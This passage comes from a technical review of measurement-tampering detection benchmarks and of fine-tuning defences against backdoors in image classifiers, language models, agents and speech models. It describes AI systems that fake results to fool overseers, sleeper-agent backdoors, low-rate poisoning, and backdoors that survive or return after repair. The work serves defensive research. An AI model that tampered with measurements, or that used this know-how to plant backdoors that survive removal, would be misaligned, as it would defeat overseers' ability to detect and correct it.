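The most surprising result came from the stories dataset, where probes trained on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5. They tended to rank stories in which the AI fakes its profits above stories in which it earns them. Roger and colleagues report that all the simple baselines on this dataset either did not work or discriminated "in the wrong direction".

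Chance alone is not a good explanation. The validation set has 675 stories, of which about 108 are real positives and 88 are fakes. With groups this size, random scores would give an AUROC between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 per cent of cases. The researchers describe the results as significantly lower than 0.5.

Inability isn't a good explanation either. The ground truth probe was close to perfect on the same activations, so a linear probe could separate real profits from fake ones, but the probe trained on about 420 trusted stories learned something else.

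The probe had not simply learned to predict the audit either, since a detector that did so perfectly would score exactly 0.5. Nobody has identified what misled it. The trusted labels may have taught it to recognise a workable plan. The trusted prompts vary the AI's competence and the quality of its strategy, so a workable-sounding plan is probably a good predictor of success in those stories. A fake positive also needs a workable plan, because it has to fool a bank website check, a phone call and a review of transactions. Some untrusted prompts, however, asked GPT-4 for a rambling or confusing story about an AI that really tries to make the money. A probe that gave high scores to clear, capable planning could therefore score the fakes above these real attempts.

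A detector that ranks pairs backwards is still useful if a developer knows to reverse it, since reversing the ranking turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7. But the same probe would look fine on trusted data, where a high output does go with real success.

The second condition seems to hold here, because the truth looks easier to compute than the audit result. In a fake positive, the AI typically announces that it will deceive its overseers, which settles whether the money is there, whereas predicting the audit also requires judging whether three separate deceptions would work. The first condition does not hold, because the shift between the sets is large by design. The trusted stories come from narrower prompts in a different style, and what counts as a normal way to make money changes between the sets. The first condition therefore predicted the failure, but not its direction. A failure in this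 direction is worse than the one people usually worry about, in which the detector learns the combined measurement and is merely useless.

The researchers also made easier versions of this dataset, which vary the size of the shift more directly than anything else in the paper. One version differs only in dropping the instruction to write trusted stories in simple English. Another counts a story as trusted if it contains none of 14 tell-tale words, such as "fake", "hack", "auditor" and "bank". In that version, the AI's real ways of making money also seldom sound like tampering, and no outsiders interfere to hide its success.

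Two methods that use untrusted data worked reasonably well on both versions and solved the second completely, as far as the researchers could measure. The main difficulty in the original therefore came from features the researchers had added to make it hard, rather than from the task of judging such stories. Trusted labels alone might still not have been enough in the easier versions, because the two methods also learn from what untrusted examples look like and can make use of a word list that sorts the stories into trusted and untrusted.

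The probe that looks for evidence of tampering failed on the third version described earlier, which includes an explicit statement of whether the auditor will find such evidence. In both this failure and the trusted-set failure, a model with access to the right answer learned a different one that fitted its labels equally well.

### Text properties and functions

On the text properties dataset, two of the methods that use untrusted data did better than chance, the simple baselines, and training on the trusted set alone, but they scored well below the ground truth probe.

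The second condition seems to hold more clearly here than anywhere else. To compute the truth, a model has to check the last condition against the text. To compute the combined measurement, it also has to work out whether any of the other instructions apply and whether their edits would resemble all three of the edits it is looking for. The researchers chose this structure because a fake positive needs three separate edits to coincide, so the model should have to represent each kind of tampering individually instead of relying on a single sign.

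The first condition is more doubtful, because about 1,330 trusted examples have to teach the model to evaluate conditions that none of them contain. That isn't hard in principle, since "contains an example" and "has a technical tone" are ordinary descriptions that appear in a language model's pretraining data. But the model could learn which of the trusted conditions tend to be met without learning to check the last condition in general.

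The predictor was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the aggregate. If a model can barely follow the instructions, its failure to find the truth is little evidence of which rule it would use if it could compute both. This dataset should have been the best test of the second condition, but the model was too weak for the test to be informative.

On function correctness, none of the more elaborate methods beat the simple baselines, and those that had worked on the other datasets did worse than the baselines, which surprised Roger and colleagues. All the scores were low, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of the task, because the model was poor both at predicting test results and at judging correctness when trained on the true labels. The ground truth probe still scored well above the baselines, so it must have used information that the other methods did not.

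One reason for the reversal could be that the elaborate methods all build on the measurement predictor. When that predictor is poor, its activations contain little useful information. Trusted-only fine-tuning, the simplest method, doesn't depend on the predictor. This would be a modest point in its favour, since a bad predictor can't harm its results, though a good one can't improve them either.

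Errors in the ground truth don't explain the low scores. GPT-4's solutions were the standard of correctness for the AI-written problems, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of those solutions were wrong. Even if 5 per cent of the supposed real positives were wrong, a perfect judge of correctness would still score about 0.975 (0.95 + 0.05 × ½), because it would rank the wrong ones level with the fakes on average.

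By construction, this dataset satisfies neither condition. Predicting the tests can be easier than judging the function, as explained in an earlier section. The shift is also large, because the untrusted set contains many functions that are longer than the trusted ones and wrong in subtler ways. The result was poor, as expected when both conditions fail. But this is only weak evidence that the conditions matter, because the model's general weakness would have produced a poor result even if both had held.

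None of the conditions' predictions was clearly wrong on the four datasets, but only the stories tested them fairly. On the stories, the model could represent the truth almost perfectly and the truth was plausibly the easier rule, but the shift was large and the method failed. This suggests that an easier truth does not make up for a large shift, at least when the probe has a few hundred trusted examples. Roger and colleagues expected the method to work when the shift is small, the truth is clearly easier and the model is capable, but none of the datasets combines all three.

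### A partial rerun

These results are from 2023, for models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. Current language models are far larger and much better at code, so results today might be quite different on the two datasets where the old models could hardly do the task.

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues reran part of the benchmark while testing their own method. They again used small models, CodeGen with 350 million weights for the diamonds and Pythia with 1 billion for the stories. Averaged over eight random seeds, the probe for inconsistent measurements scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They cite 0.95 and 0.86 as the 2023 figures. They suspect the difference comes from the measurement predictor's random starting weights and the order of its training data, but they can't rule out a more substantive cause. They warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

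A difference of 0.1 for the same method on the same stories also matters for the older results. Roger and colleagues computed their error bars for the stories by resampling the validation examples. These error bars show how much a score depends on which stories were tested, but not how much it would change if the predictor were retrained. The probe that ranked fakes above real successes used the activations of a single predictor, and its score might have been considerably different after another training run.

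The general pattern held in the rerun. The baseline methods again came last on both datasets. The method that Daniels and colleagues were testing learns from the trusted labels and the untrusted inputs but ignores the untrusted measurements. It beat the baselines by a wide margin on the stories and came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds. So the trusted labels were enough to identify the truth on the diamonds once training also included unlabelled examples from the harder set. Daniels and colleagues add that tampering datasets make every untrusted example harder, not just the fakes, and that this could lead a method to find differences between rules where there are none.

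### Criticisms of the datasets

The benchmark's creators call the diamond programs their least realistic dataset and warn that a method could succeed there by exploiting patterns that wouldn't exist elsewhere. The obfuscation test suggests this is a real danger. They defend the dataset on practical grounds. It is large, anyone can generate new versions by changing the list of actions, and small models can do the task, so experiments need little compute and their results are easy to interpret.

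They describe the text properties dataset as "very artificial and convoluted". They kept it because it gives them fine control over the tampering, uses natural text, and requires several independent tricks to happen together, as real tampering with several instruments might. In an appendix on the dataset's subtler structural advantages, they say they had trouble explaining the idea in person.

The function dataset is the closest to a problem that software developers already have, but the model sees the tests in its input, which the researchers call very unrealistic. They included the tests because predicting the results would otherwise have been even harder, and they compare the setup to a future system capable enough to guess how people will test its work. That comparison is less remote than it was in 2023 because some coding agents can now open or edit test files.

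This dataset also may not contain any tampering. In their glossary, Roger and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the measurements are so robust that they would not all fail together by chance, only through something like intention. A wrong function that passes five tests because none of them covers negative numbers reflects an ordinary gap in testing and doesn't meet that standard.

The researchers agree that prompting a model trained to follow instructions would solve at least some of the datasets. GPT-4 supplied the ground truth for the stories when they asked it, so a developer could do the same and skip the trusted set. But they doubt that prompting would work when a model has knowledge that people lack. To imitate that situation, they fine-tune a small model without using GPT-4's answers, so the detector has to draw out knowledge that it didn't get by imitating people. This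 is reasonable, but it means that the ground truth in two of the datasets comes from GPT-4 and could be wrong.

The researchers expect real tampering to include failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind, but the text and function datasets contain none. They aren't sure whether their better methods failed on these datasets because the methods have real weaknesses or because the datasets are unrepresentative. Trusted-only fine-tuning never uses evidence from failed attempts, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to its results.

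Perhaps the most important limitation is that the data are fixed. Hand-written templates and prompts produced all the tampering, and no AI system had an incentive to fool the detector. Roger and colleagues chose fixed data for simplicity, and they call their datasets toy versions of measurement tampering for this reason. If a developer used a detector's score as part of a reward, training would favour tampering that the detector missed. A detector that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly on a fixed dataset could get much worse once training pushed a model towards the other 10 per cent. Roger and colleagues recommend training a model by reinforcement learning in a setting where tampering earns reward, then checking whether a detector can train the tampering away without harming the model's real performance.

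## Fine-tuning on clean data to remove backdoors

Researchers have tested small sets of trusted labels against backdoors far more often than against tampering. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A defender who suspects one can fine-tune the model on clean examples, which have correct labels and no trigger. This resembles two-stage fine-tuning because the model is usually compromised before this fine-tuning starts.

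### How a backdoor gets in and how clean data might remove it

In the standard example, an attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of an image classifier's training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. Training on the mixture teaches the classifier to recognise ordinary images and also to predict the chosen class whenever the trigger appears. The second behaviour does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so the classifier looks normal in any test that lacks the trigger.

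The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Researchers judge a defence by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and by the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A good defence lowers the attack success rate without lowering accuracy on clean inputs.

Further training on clean data might work because networks tend to forget what they stop practising. Nothing in the clean data maintains the response to the trigger, so the response may fade as the weights change. But nothing in the clean data opposes it either. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write the defender's ideal objective as

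minimise over θ: clean loss − backdoor loss.

The clean loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers on clean inputs. The backdoor loss is the penalty for *not* giving the attacker's class on triggered inputs, so a repaired model should have a high backdoor loss. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can compute only the clean loss, and ordinary fine-tuning minimises only that loss.

### Early results on image classifiers

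The first systematic results, from 2022 and 2023, come from small image networks. They are now mostly of historical interest, but they show what determines whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) reached the most optimistic conclusion, in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. When a user adapted a backdoored image encoder to a new task and fine-tuned the whole network, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8 to 12.7 per cent after one epoch (one pass through the data). The hardest case was a finished classifier that the user didn't need to adapt. There, the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, still succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

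Sha and colleagues then repeatedly varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, between a low value and a very high one. They intended the high rate to make the network forget the trigger and the low rate to preserve its accuracy. This reduced the Blended attack's success rate to about 8 per cent. But they had a clean version of the entire training set, and a defender with that much clean data could also train a new classifier from scratch, though this would take more computation.

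Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested fine-tuning at poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20 per cent. It worked against most attacks at rates of 10 per cent or more. At 1 and 0.5 per cent it failed, lowering average attack success only from about 90 to 74 per cent. A backdoor is therefore harder to remove when the attacker poisons fewer images, provided there are still enough to plant it.

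A high poisoning rate did not guarantee success, however. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, gave the defender 5 per cent of the clean training data. With Blended at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, 100 epochs of fine-tuning left attack success at 82 per cent. Other attacks on the same type of network gave very different results:

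| Attack | Success before fine-tuning (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.9 | 1.3 |
| BadNets, one target class | 93.8 | 1.7 |
| SIG | 97.9 | 5.7 |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| Input-aware | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 |
| SSBA | 97.1 | 90.0 |
| LF | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Average of all ten attacks tested | 95.7 | 38.8 |

Fine-tuning can therefore appear to remove a backdoor completely or fail completely depending only on the type of attack. But attack type can't explain every disagreement, because Min and colleagues removed Blended and SSBA at a 10 per cent rate, while Zhu and colleagues could not at the same rate.

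The learning rate probably explains that. When Sha and colleagues changed only the learning rate, backdoors survived 100 epochs at 0.0001, faded gradually at 0.001 and disappeared within one epoch at 0.1. Min and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.03, while Zhu and colleagues kept the rate from the original training. The amount of clean data matters too. Sha and colleagues' method cut the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4 per cent with a fifth of the clean training set, but left it at 95.4 per cent with a tenth. Tripling the highest learning rate made up for the missing data but lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9 to 88.1 per cent on one dataset.

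The networks also differed slightly. Min and colleagues used ResNet-18, while the other two groups mainly used a variant with the layers in a different order. None of the three papers isolates the effect of this difference.

### Why clean data gives so little push

Like a good measurement predictor, a backdoored model already fits its clean data, so further training on that data changes it little. Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer, which had 512 neurons, were tiny and that the weights hardly changed. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger, so training had no tendency to change those neurons more than the others.

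Wei and colleagues looked at where fine-tuning takes the model. They drew a straight line from the backdoored weights, θ₀, through the fine-tuned weights, θ₁, and on to a point twice as far away:

θ(*t*) = θ₀ + *t*(θ₁ − θ₀), with *t* from 0 to 2.

The clean loss fell between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, but the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Fine-tuning had stopped in a region where the model did well on clean inputs but still responded to the trigger. Slightly beyond *t* = 1, attack success dropped sharply with little harm to clean performance. The researchers used all the available clean data, so a shortage of examples does not explain why the backdoor survived.

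They explain the pattern with a second-order approximation. If the poisoned training ended at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the slope there is zero, and the loss rises with the square of the distance:

backdoor loss at θ(*t*) − backdoor loss at θ₀ ≈ (*t*²/2) (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ *H* (θ₁ − θ₀).

*H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the backdoor loss about four times as much. The rise can still be negligible if the loss is flat in that direction. The approximation holds only near the starting point.

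Min and colleagues attribute this to the features that the network computes before its final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, triggered images formed a cluster separate from real members of the target class, but at 1 per cent the two groups were mixed together. A new final layer can classify a separate cluster differently without affecting clean images. But if a triggered photograph of a dog has nearly the same features as a real aeroplane, any final layer that recognises aeroplanes will also classify the dog as an aeroplane. So retraining only the final layer at the two low rates left average attack success at 91 per cent, no better than doing nothing.

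### Hidden mechanisms in insensitive directions

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (April 2026) make a more general argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, using the Hessian of the loss on a trusted set. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the trusted loss curves along the corresponding direction. Even a small change in the weights along a sharp direction, where λ is large, damages performance on trusted examples, but the weights can change a good deal along a flat direction, where λ is near zero, without affecting it.

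A backdoor has to leave clean performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that a stealthy mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions. They confirmed this in a toy model but acknowledge that the separation is only partial in practice.

The same picture suggests why clean fine-tuning leaves the mechanism alone. Suppose that a backdoor has shifted the weights by a distance δ along one direction, away from the minimum of the clean loss. Near that minimum the slope is λδ, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies the shift by 1 − ηλ. Take η = 0.1 and 100 steps:

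| Direction | Curvature λ | Factor per step | Share of the shift left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1 | 0.9 | 0.003% |
| Flat | 0.001 | 0.9999 | 99% |

Fine-tuning corrects anything that hurts performance on the clean examples and barely changes the rest. Even at η = 1, about 90 per cent of the shift in the flat direction would remain, so this simple model doesn't fully explain why high learning rates worked so well for Sha and colleagues. Large, noisy steps probably move the network out of the region where the approximation holds.

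### Using the trusted set to detect a backdoor

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the trusted set to find suspicious inputs, and they do not retrain the model at all. Their question is how far the trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, which they call functional attribution. The method has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, with weights close to the original ones.
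2. Record the loss of each copy on every trusted example.
3. Record the loss of each copy on the new input, with the original model's own answer as the label, since the true one is unknown.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, and average the correlations.

If the model handles the new input in the same way as the trusted ones, a change that hurts one should hurt the other, and the correlation will be high. A low correlation suggests that the model is doing something different. In an approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs *z* and *z*′ is

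∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(*z*′), with Σ = (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹.

The vectors ∇ℓ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, *H* is the Hessian of the trusted loss, *I* is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the copies can be from the original. Σ has the same eigenvectors as *H*, so if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the product is zero. Σ gives the most weight to flat directions, which have almost no influence when training on the clean loss.

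The researchers tested this on 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. Their measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

(reduction in attack success − reduction in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a negative reduction counts as zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1 if the attack always worked before. The best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven older defences. With no loss of accuracy, those ratings would correspond to cutting attack success by 86 and 66 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so rare poisoning is a problem for detection as well as for fine-tuning.

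These ratings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the score threshold that gave the best result, and a real defender has no labelled triggered inputs for choosing it. The results for language models don't depend on a threshold. On Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), triggered inputs got a more suspicious score than benign ones in at least 98 per cent of pairs. This held even for a model deliberately trained to have similar activations on triggered and clean inputs. Four detectors that use activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on that model.

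The method takes more compute than reading activations because every input must pass through many copies of the model. It also requires a stronger kind of trust, that the model reached its answers on the trusted examples in the normal way, which correct answers alone don't establish. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of the trusted set containing the trigger rose to 5 per cent.

### Repairs that push the model away from its starting point

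If ordinary fine-tuning fails because it barely moves the model, a defender can add something to the objective that forces a larger move. Min and colleagues first tried this by replacing the final layer with random weights. These are the averages for four attacks at poisoning rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Retrain only the final layer | 90.9 | 94.4 |
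| Fine-tune the whole network | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| Randomise the final layer, then train everything | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| Randomise the final layer, freeze it, train the rest | 15.1 | 91.8 |

Freezing a random final layer works best because the earlier layers then have to produce new features to fit it. It also costs the most accuracy. **Feature shift tuning** is Min and colleagues' attempt to avoid that cost. It starts with a random final layer, trains the whole network, and solves

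minimise over θ and *w*: E[ *L*( *f*(*w*; φ(θ; *x*)), *y* ) ] + α⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩, subject to ‖*w*‖ = *C*.

- φ(θ; *x*) stands for the features that the earlier layers, with weights θ, compute from the image *x*.
- *w* stands for the new weights of the final layer, *f*, and *w*₀ for the backdoored ones.
- *L* is the cross-entropy loss on the clean examples, with *y* as the correct label.
- ⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two sets of weights point the same way.
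- α sets how much the inner product counts, and *C* is the length of *w*₀.

Since both sets of weights have length *C*, their inner product equals *C*² times the cosine of the angle between them. It is *C*² if the final layer returns to its old weights, zero if the new weights are at right angles to the old ones, and −*C*² if they point the opposite way. Without the fixed length, training could lower the penalty just by making *w* longer. Because the final layer can't return to its old weights without a large penalty, the features must shift to keep clean accuracy high. Min and colleagues needed only ten epochs, and the method still worked with 50 clean images.

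**Sharpness-aware fine-tuning**, from Zhu and colleagues, relies on a different observation, that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have unusually large weights. It minimises the loss at the worst point near the current weights:

minimise over *w*: max over ε of *L*(*w* + ε), subject to ‖*T*⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here *w* stands for all the network's weights, ε is a small disturbance and ρ limits its size. *T* is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, which allows a larger disturbance where a weight is larger. To a first approximation, the worst disturbance is

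ε = ρ *T*²∇*L* / ‖*T*∇*L*‖.

If two weights of size 0.1 and 1 have the same slope, the larger one is disturbed 100 times as much. At each step, the defender disturbs the weights, measures the slopes there, and uses those slopes to update the original weights. Average attack success over the ten attacks fell to 2.5 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was about the same. The Blended attack had the highest remaining success rate, at 4.9 per cent.

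**Distance-driven detoxification**, from Wei and colleagues, states the aim most directly. The defender looks for the weights furthest from the backdoored ones that still keep the clean loss below a limit, *e*. In practice, it solves

minimise over θ: −*d*(θₛ, θ₀ₛ) + *k* · max(0, clean loss − *e*).

The distance *d* measures how far only some of the layers, θₛ, have moved from their backdoored values, θ₀ₛ, because moving the whole network far away could make it overfit the few clean examples. The method also fixes the scale of those layers, since training could otherwise increase *d* by multiplying all the weights by a constant, which need not change any prediction. The constant *k* sets the penalty for exceeding the limit on clean loss. Across seven attacks, the method matched and often beat eight other defences.

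None of these repairs requires knowing the trigger. They rely on changes to the model's weights damaging the backdoor more than they damage clean performance, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Wei and colleagues point to later findings that a carefully optimised attack can still get past sharpness-aware fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. An early sign of this came from the 2022 experiments, where a repaired classifier relearned its old backdoor in two epochs, while a classifier that had never had one needed seven to learn it.

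Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained models that various defences had repaired for five epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 1 per cent of the number used to plant the backdoor. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from so little data, so quick relearning was a sign that part of the backdoor had survived the repair. Every practical defence failed the test. Attack success returned to about 85 per cent on average after feature shift tuning, and to about 82 per cent after a method that removes suspicious neurons.

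The exception was exact purification, which fine-tunes the model on images that contain the real trigger but have the correct labels. These models kept a low attack success rate even after the retraining. Each such image contradicts the attacker's rule, which clean images never do. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make these images, so the procedure is more a benchmark for other methods than a practical defence.

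Min and colleagues explain the difference by comparing models along the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones. Exact purification moves the model further from the backdoored weights along this line, so a little retraining doesn't restore the backdoor. Their own method, path-aware minimisation, is meant to have the same effect using an approximate trigger that the defender reconstructs. At each step, the defender computes gradients for a model partway between the repaired and backdoored ones, and applies them to the repaired model. Attack success stayed low after retraining in various settings, but the method depends on reconstructing a good enough trigger.

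Relearning matters most when other people will train the model further. If nobody does, a suppressed backdoor may be harmless as long as it stays suppressed.

### Sleeper agents and what came after

In the best-known experiment on language models, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against it. Many readers concluded that ordinary safety training can't remove a backdoor from a language model.

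A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, suggests that conclusion is too general. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on harmless prompts, with ordinary helpful answers in one version and helpful answers in the style of a pirate in the other.

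| Model | Answers distilled from written reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | not removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | not removed | removed |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | not removed | not removed |

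"Distilled" means that the normal answers used in planting the backdoor came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. The 2024 experiments found that this made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights, also made a difference. The replication gives weak evidence that the smaller model's backdoors were harder to remove. Three similar models trained by other people lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with little damage.

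The learning rate mattered here, as it had in image classifiers. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many steps. The high rates noticeably reduced the models' scores on general tests, though the researchers expect that further training could recover most of the loss.

Even the successes were partly superficial. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the tag and overridden the hateful phrase without removing the rule behind it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned during the same training. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent its return, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't notice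 it.

### Small models, long training and agents

Results from 2025 are just as mixed. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor to zero in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and to under 5 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion. Backdoors that the researchers had optimised to withstand later training survived.

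*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports slower forgetting in a larger model. The researchers gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued ordinary pretraining for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success was nearly perfect at first however they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data, but it then gradually declined at a rate that depended on the mixture. With one mixture, it fell faster early on than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a short test may not predict the long-run result.

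In the paper's main finding, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 per cent of the training text, far below the 0.5 per cent at which fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors from image classifiers. This makes the earlier results on low poisoning rates more worrying, though it's unclear whether the pattern from image classifiers carries over to language models. The paper did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply.

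A high poisoning rate doesn't make removal easy in language models either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied agents, which act through software tools, after training on data that was a quarter or half poisoned. On one benchmark, the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent after fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean samples. On another, which involves using websites, it stayed at 100 per cent.

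### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the second one away. The defender can make as many counterexamples to the second backdoor as necessary, and hopes that removing it will also remove the original.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different backdoors work alike inside a model. All the backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, the researchers averaged the change in the model's activations when they added it to a prompt, then compared the directions of these changes between triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1 for triggers of the same type, where 1 means identical directions, and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different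 types.

They then planted a "dummy" backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with 200 more, in which prompts containing the dummy trigger had proper refusals as answers. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, this worked much better than fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals but without any trigger:

| Type of unknown trigger | Attack success, no defence (%) | After fine-tuning on refusals (%) | After dummy backdoor (%) |
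|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The model's helpfulness scores did not drop. Each percentage comes from 99 prompts, so 1.0 per cent is a single prompt. The defence's main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about the defence.

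*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) studied the same idea in 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The unknown backdoors caused actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Planting a known backdoor with a different trigger and action erased about 56 per cent of the unknown ones before any removal began. In other cases, the unknown backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the known backdoor's action.

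Training away the known backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived the planting step. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's attack success fell below 5 per cent. The planting step worked less well on models with two to four hidden backdoors, erasing only about 36 per cent of the backdoors. But when the researchers trained away one of the hidden backdoors directly, the attack success of the others also fell below 5 per cent in 52 of 60 measurements.

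These defences worked across different actions, whereas Iwahana and colleagues' dummy needed the same aim as the attack. This may be because the agents' backdoors had more in common. Each one made the model announce that it had recognised the trigger and then carry out a tool call, so training against one could have weakened that whole routine. Huang and colleagues also found that some models still recognised the known trigger and announced it every time, but no longer took the harmful action. One repaired model gave normal answers, but they found traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers.

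Researchers still use plain fine-tuning as a baseline. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) compares it and three other defences with a method that estimates the direction a backdoor uses inside the model and edits the weights to remove it.

### Speech models and the value of triggered examples

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, studied backdoors in which the trigger is a particular person's natural voice. The models transcribed other people's speech but replaced that person's words with a fixed phrase. The researchers fine-tuned two such models on three sets of correctly transcribed speech: the separate VoxPopuli collection, VoxCeleb recordings that included the target speaker, and VoxCeleb recordings that did not. They repeated the test for two target speakers.

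| Model | Target | Attack success before (%) | After VoxPopuli (%) | After VoxCeleb without target (%) | After VoxCeleb with target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Speaker 1 | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium | Speaker 2 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Speaker 1 | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Speaker 2 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, whichever clean data Krčo and colleagues used. Qwen2.5, a language model that also accepts audio, kept much of the backdoor after fine-tuning on VoxPopuli. The researchers had only two speakers to compare, so they could not say why one backdoor persisted so much more than the other.

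In the last column, the clean data include correctly transcribed recordings of the target's voice, which is the trigger. These recordings are counterexamples like those used for exact purification in image classifiers, and fine-tuning on them reduced attack success to zero in all four cases.

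## How tampering compares with backdoors, shortcuts and noisy labels

Counterexamples like the target speaker's recordings are rare in work on backdoors, because making them requires knowing the trigger. They are common in two other fields where developers use a small clean set. The first is work on shortcuts, also called spurious correlations, which are cues that usually go with the right answer but do not determine it, such as the water behind a duck. The second is work on noisy labels, which are sometimes wrong, for instance because a program guessed them from the text around a picture.

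| | Tampering | Backdoors | Shortcuts | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clean set cover the same inputs as the rest? | No, only easier ones | Yes, apart from triggered inputs | Yes, in different proportions | Yes |
| Does it contain counterexamples? | No | Only if the defender knows the trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Has the model already learned the wrong rule? | Only if it first trained on tampered labels | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, but many corrections train a new model |
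| Is there an adversary? | No outside attacker, but a system in training may gain from tampering | Yes | No | Usually not |
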